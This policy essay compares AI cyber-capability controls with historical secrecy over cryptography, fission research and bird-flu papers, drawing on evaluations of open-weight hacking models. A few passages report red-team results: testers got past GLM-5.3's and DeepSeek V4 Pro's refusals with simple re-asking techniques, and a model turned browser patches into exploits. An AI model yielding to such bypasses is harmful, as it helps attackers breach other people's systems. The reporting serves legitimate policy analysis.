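The government also has expertise in hacking, as two civilian institutes showed in a joint test of the AI model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The testers gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

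Ball and Ramakrishnan complained in 2025 of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in frontier AI, which can be true even though its hacking tests are good. They considered other dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive developers, still "murky and contested", and no agency has decades of practice at measuring those. The NSA missed the threat in Rivest's grant application even though it specialized in cryptography.

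The comparison is weakest on how often problem cases arise. By 1984 the NSA had objected to about one paper in 22. A paper's danger depended on its particular result, so a harmless paper could follow a dangerous one. AI models tend to improve with each generation, so once one model passes a fixed threshold, most later flagship models will too. Four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did.

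Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate large developers instead of individual models, using a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research. They gave the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in a California bill vetoed that September. Their proposal relies on the small number of American developers, which is the strongest part of the comparison with cryptography, but it does not help with developers abroad.

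### What a company can do that an author could not

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, choose its customers and withdraw the model. An author or a company that releases open weights lacks these controls, so a reviewer's mistake about a closed model is easier to correct.

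A hazard filter also controls how people use knowledge. A reviewer of papers had to make the same decision for all readers, so a cut that hindered a foreign government hindered students too. A filter can let a student's request through and block someone else's, although it makes many mistakes when dangerous requests are rare. The drawback is that the company has to monitor its customers' conversations, whereas the cryptography review never required anyone to watch what readers did with a paper.

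Another difference is that good codes mainly protect their users, whereas a hacking model can help someone break into a stranger's computer, though it can also help the owner find the flaw first. In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release.

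Even publishing a security fix can help attackers. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

A short delay can be worth more for hacking tools than it was for codes. A government that adopts a strong cipher may keep it for decades, so the NSA gained little from holding back a paper for a few months. A software flaw, however, stops being useful to attackers once everyone has repaired it. Suppose defenders with early access to an AI model repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. If attackers got a similar model four months later, a quarter of the flaws would be left. If they got it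 seven months later, about 9% would be left.

The head start helps only people who get access and can act on it. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company had used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic, replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

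### How far open-weight models trail

An American agreement can keep an AI capability scarce only until someone outside the agreement offers it. Several groups have estimated this delay by comparing the release dates of open-weight models with those of the closed models they match.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
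| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | About 8 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The American figures come from two evaluations. The later one found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as a closed model from February and as capable overall as one from the previous December (CAISI, 2026). The earlier one tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The newest estimate comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

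How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, so public tests probably make open models look closer than they are. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

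Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. Lee and Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag is less alarming, because counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both results may be right, since building attacks is only one part of hacking, but Anthropic competes with the company that made GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee's claim that a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity rests partly on a finding from an American developer that closely matches Anthropic's, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

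Even on the longer estimates, defenders have only months. The government's preview can use up some of that time, because Executive Order 14409 puts it before the release to other trusted partners. If a company would otherwise have given those partners the model immediately, a 30-day preview cuts a four-month head start to three months. In the example above, 35% of the flaws would then remain instead of 25%. Officials could avoid most of this loss by testing the model while the developer is still finishing it.

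Open-weight models are also cheap to use and hard to protect against misuse. UK AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each hacking task it reliably solved, against $12.50 for a comparable closed model. When the model refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. According to the House committee, press reports linked a DeepSeek model to break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026.

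American law has limited reach over these developers. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, built its GLM-5.3 model while on a Commerce Department list that restricts American exports to it. The Next Web reported in August that the White House framework did not cover open-source models.

Foreign developers sometimes take precautions, however. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, though no American agreement required it to. Baptista and Chen quoted an observer calling Chinese practice "becoming more sophisticated". Z.ai also argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools, much as Hellman had argued for businesses in 1977. It released the weights under a permissive licence after the two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

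Foreign AI developers may also depend partly on American models. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress came from copying American models' answers through fraudulent accounts. If so, restricting access to American models might slow the foreign ones, whereas the Israeli cryptographers of 1986 needed nothing from the NSA. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 directly on hacking exercises, so copying was not its only method. Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI security company, doubted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China had the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model.

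### How physicists kept fission papers secret

Physicists first tried to agree on secrecy in the spring of 1939 but failed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, describes how a group of them enlisted Niels Bohr's help to stop publication on uranium fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused, apparently because one letter had gone to the American journal *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Publication continued freely for about another year.

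The field of fission research was about as large as cryptography was in 1982. Nearly a hundred papers on fission appeared in the year after its discovery. In April 1940, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. Frank Jewett headed the publications committee, according to *Interview of Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975). Some authors were already asking for advice. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Leo Szilard, the best-known advocate of secrecy, a letter he had written for *Physical Review* and asked whether to withhold it.

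This time the agreement worked. *Scientists with a secret*, in Physics Today, describes the physicists' self-censorship as fairly complete more than a year after the 1939 attempt. In March 1946 the editor of *Physical Review* sent the American Physical Society's president a list of 18 withheld letters and articles, two of which announced element 94, now called plutonium (APS News, 2024). Time reported during the war that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one, and a foreign physicist could have guessed from this that the Americans were hiding something.

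The physicists had advantages over the cryptographers. They understood the danger themselves, so they did not have to trust an agency that kept its reasons secret. War had begun in Europe, so they had a likely enemy in mind. They could expect to publish later, and a few journals controlled access to print. Even the wartime Office of Censorship, which asked periodicals from 1943 to avoid atomic subjects, could not legally compel them, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

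Some AI developers have behaved more like the physicists of 1940 than the cryptographers of 1981. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview before the government had any review procedure, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptography results to officials before announcing them. But Joliot's refusal shows that one outsider can undo an agreement, and at least seven Chinese developers could now do the same.

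### Why the bird-flu restrictions failed

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. H5N1 had already killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The US government had funded both studies, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

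The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. Like the cryptography panel of 1981, the board could only advise, but it was much larger. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting experts and 15 non-voting federal agencies and departments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously that December that the papers should be published only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* explains that those details were planned to go to authorised researchers.

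The plan failed within months. In a letter from a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to review revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread. The board decided that the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed and recommended full publication. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work". They had no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May.

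Secrecy had also come late, a problem the NSA had feared with cryptography papers. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta the previous September.

Scientists were more willing to pause research than to withhold its results. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to the experiments. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a group of 40 began the halt, and it lasted a year. The researchers had proposed the halt themselves, which may help explain why it outlasted the board's advice.

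A closed AI model avoids the problem that defeated the biosecurity board, because a company can give defenders access through accounts it can later cancel, without giving anyone the weights. Choosing which foreign governments, hospitals and small software projects should get access is still difficult. The methods behind the December cryptography discoveries are more like the bird flu case, because engineers in many countries may need them to repair their systems, and a company cannot withdraw a method once it has shared it.

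### Six predictions for the end of 2027

If the cryptography record is useful, it should help predict what happens next. The percentages below are rough judgements.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer publicly disputes the NSA's decision on whether its model is covered | The NSA confirms that it has labelled ten or more models, and no developer has objected in public | 60% |
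| If officials trace a serious attack to a model that the NSA tested and cleared, a binding federal restriction on models follows within 90 days | Such an attack happens and only voluntary measures follow | 75% |
| Any publicly known export order on an American AI model ends within six months | One lasts longer | 80% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep giving the government early access while it delays fewer than a quarter of their major releases | One of them stops although delays are that rare | 80% |
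| The best open-weight model stays within 12 months of the best closed model at hacking | UK AISI, CAISI or Epoch AI measures a larger gap | 90% |
| At least two of those three companies allow ordinary customers more security work than in December 2026 | At least two refuse more of the same requests | 70% |

Secret standards caused quarrels in cryptography. Davida and Nicolai fought orders that came without reasons, and Fred Weingarten of the NSF refused to accept secret advice on grants. In AI, most public objections to the classified threshold have come from outsiders such as the Federation of American Scientists. Developers have more to lose by complaining, since the government buys their products and can restrict their exports. The prediction that secret standards will cause similar quarrels in AI is therefore only slightly more likely than not to hold.

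The cryptography record gives little support to the prediction about compulsion. Public-key cryptography was the kind of breakthrough the NSA feared, and Inman asked for a law after it appeared, but Congress never passed one. Nuclear secrecy did become compulsory under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but that law followed a voluntary system that had largely worked. The prediction depends mostly on the government's quick use of an export order in June 2026.

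Publicity seems to have helped end several orders. The government lifted the order on Nicolai 33 days after *Science* reported it, and the one on the Israeli researchers within two days of calls to the NSA. An obscure patent application from 1933, by contrast, was still secret in 1980. The June export order, public from the first evening, lasted 18 days. Publicity may not be the only reason these orders ended, because the press is more likely to hear about weak orders, and Anthropic also made concessions. A fair test would compare public orders with confidential ones, but only the government can count the confidential ones.

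Researchers kept sending their papers to the NSA for years while it rarely objected. OpenAI reluctantly accepted one 12-day restriction in 2026. The test has to measure delays as a share of releases, because a company might tolerate one delay a year but not one for every model. Companies could also stay in the arrangement despite frequent delays because they fear losing their main product, a risk that professors who ignored the NSA did not face.

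Outsiders had weakened the cryptography arrangement by the early 1990s, through foreign research, Gilmore's posting and PGP. The AI estimates already suggest that outsiders would weaken a similar arrangement for AI, so the cryptography record adds little to this prediction. The prediction is most likely to fail if closed models suddenly improve in ways that open models cannot copy. UK AISI warned that its July result did not show whether open models would match the large advances of April 2026.

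Commercial demand helped loosen the encryption export rules, with banks among the first to benefit. It may be loosening AI controls too. Anthropic has narrowed its filters, and in June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. Neither company has shown that sales were the reason, and defenders also need these tools. Demand has a clearer effect on policy for open models. The House committee examined why Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool were adopting Chinese models, and found that American developers offered no open-weight alternative with competitive price and performance. The committee called for building one in the first group of recommendations in its report.
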